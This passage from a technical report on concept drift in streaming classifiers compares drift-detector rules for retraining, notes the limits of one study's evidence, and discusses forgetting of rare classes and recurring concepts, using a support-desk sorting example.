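| Random forest | 75.4% / 0 | 80.5% / 12,493 | 77.0% / 1,649 | 78.6% / 3,933 |
| XGBoost (another tree ensemble) | 67.7% / 0 | 78.2% / 12,493 | 72.4% / 1,451 | 71.0% / 3,800 |
| Logistic regression | 75.4% / 0 | 76.3% / 12,493 | 77.0% / 1,000 | 77.2% / 3,583 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.8% / 0 | 75.4% / 12,493 | 62.8% / 1,254 | 65.3% / 4,270 |
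| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 46.8% / 0 | 71.6% / 12,493 | 59.1% / 1,254 | 53.4% / 4,807 |

The sliding window was the most accurate rule, or tied for first, with 10 of the 11 classifiers tested. Cluster detectors were more accurate than the single detector with seven classifiers and less accurate with four. The F1 scores followed much the same pattern. The random forest's F1 score was 78.1% with the sliding window, 76.7% with cluster detectors and 75.5% with the single detector.

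Cabrera Martin and colleagues conclude that cluster detectors offer the best balance between accuracy and computation, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Cluster detectors led to far less training than the sliding window, but with most classifiers they led to two to five times as much as the single detector. Training after each alarm also used two batches with cluster detectors and only one with the single detector. Any gain in accuracy could therefore come from the additional data, because no version of the experiment changed only the number of detectors. The study also tested two rules that assign detectors to groups of features, but each of those detectors receives every error, so they nearly always behaved like the single detector.

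The reduction in training examples depends on how often alarms occur. On the datasets with numerical targets, models updated using cluster detectors trained on an average of 9,050 to 10,850 examples, depending on the model. The sliding window used about 14,300, and the single detector used between 2,225 and 3,725. On the larger of these datasets, on superconducting materials, cluster detectors raised so many alarms that three of the six models trained on 24,000 to 26,000 examples, compared with 20,500 for the sliding window.

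None of the rules saves labels, since all the detectors monitor errors.

The experiment also provides little evidence about local drift, meaning a change in part of a class. The streams present one cluster at a time, so each transition is a virtual drift that affects most of the inputs, and the clusters recur. A model that kept learning from all past examples would eventually cover all five clusters, but the study did not include one. The results for the adaptive Hoeffding tree are hard to interpret because, under the two detector rules, it received labels only after alarms and could not adapt in between. Each figure comes from single runs, so a difference of one or two points may be due to chance.

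### Damage to classes that have not changed

The cluster rule raises local alarms but refits the whole model, which can erase parts that were still correct. Retraining had this effect on the wine data under the single detector. A random forest trained only on the first batch was right 55.0% of the time, but retraining it on the current batch after each alarm lowered accuracy to 52.4%. Each retraining replaced what the forest had learned with rules from a few hundred recent examples, mostly from one or two clusters.

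At the support desk, rare classes are most at risk. If the company retrains the sorter on the latest 1,000 messages after a drift in refund requests, the training data contain about 100 refund requests but only ten safety complaints. Recall on safety complaints could fall sharply even though those complaints haven't changed. Neural networks can forget such classes even when training continues from the existing model, as malware classifiers did when researchers trained them only on new families.

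A single window length cannot suit both groups. A window has to cover 20,000 messages to hold 200 safety complaints. If refund requests drift, the new ones will outnumber the old ones in that window only after 10,000 messages, five times the m/s estimate for the class.

The company could instead keep the latest 200 examples of each class, however old they are. After 2,000 messages, the refund examples would all be new, and the safety complaints would still be there. This works when whole classes drift and labels arrive promptly. If only the refund requests sent by chat have changed, the stored examples also have to reflect the mix of chat and email. If a class has changed but too few new labels arrive for it, its outdated examples will stay for a long time.

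Replacing only part of a model limits the damage from a false alarm to the inputs that use that part. In an adaptive tree, a false alarm at a low node affects a small group of messages, and the replacement branch takes over only if it is more accurate. That is probably one reason branch replacement did well in Aguiar and Cano's benchmark even though ADWIN raised so many false alarms.

### When an old concept returns

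Suppose gift-wrapping questions make up 1% of the messages in December and disappear in January. If the company starts again with a new sorter in spring, it will have no examples of them. When the questions return, the new sorter needs 200 of them to learn to sort them, which takes 20 days at ten a day, and by then Christmas is nearly over. A plain Hoeffding tree would still have the old counts in its leaves and could sort the first gift-wrapping question correctly.

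Deleting old knowledge because no current message uses it can therefore hurt a classifier when an earlier concept returns. The sliding window in the comparison by Cabrera Martin and colleagues had this weakness, since it no longer held a cluster's earlier examples when the cluster came back. An ensemble can avoid the problem if it keeps members that learned the earlier concept and gives them more weight when their accuracy improves. An ensemble that always drops its weakest member may already have discarded those members.

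A returning concept may also explain the one case in which Aguiar and Cano saw an advantage in starting again with a new tree. Their example of multi-class global drift appears to come from a stream in which clusters vanish and later return. The new tree did better for a while after the change, but the plain tree, which had kept the old counts, was more accurate at the end.

What a model learned earlier helps only if it is still correct. If the company has moved gift-wrapping questions to another queue over the summer, the plain tree will send the first of these questions to the wrong team, and its old counts will slow the correction. Storing the old model separately is safer, because the program can compare it with the current one on the first labelled questions of the season before using either.
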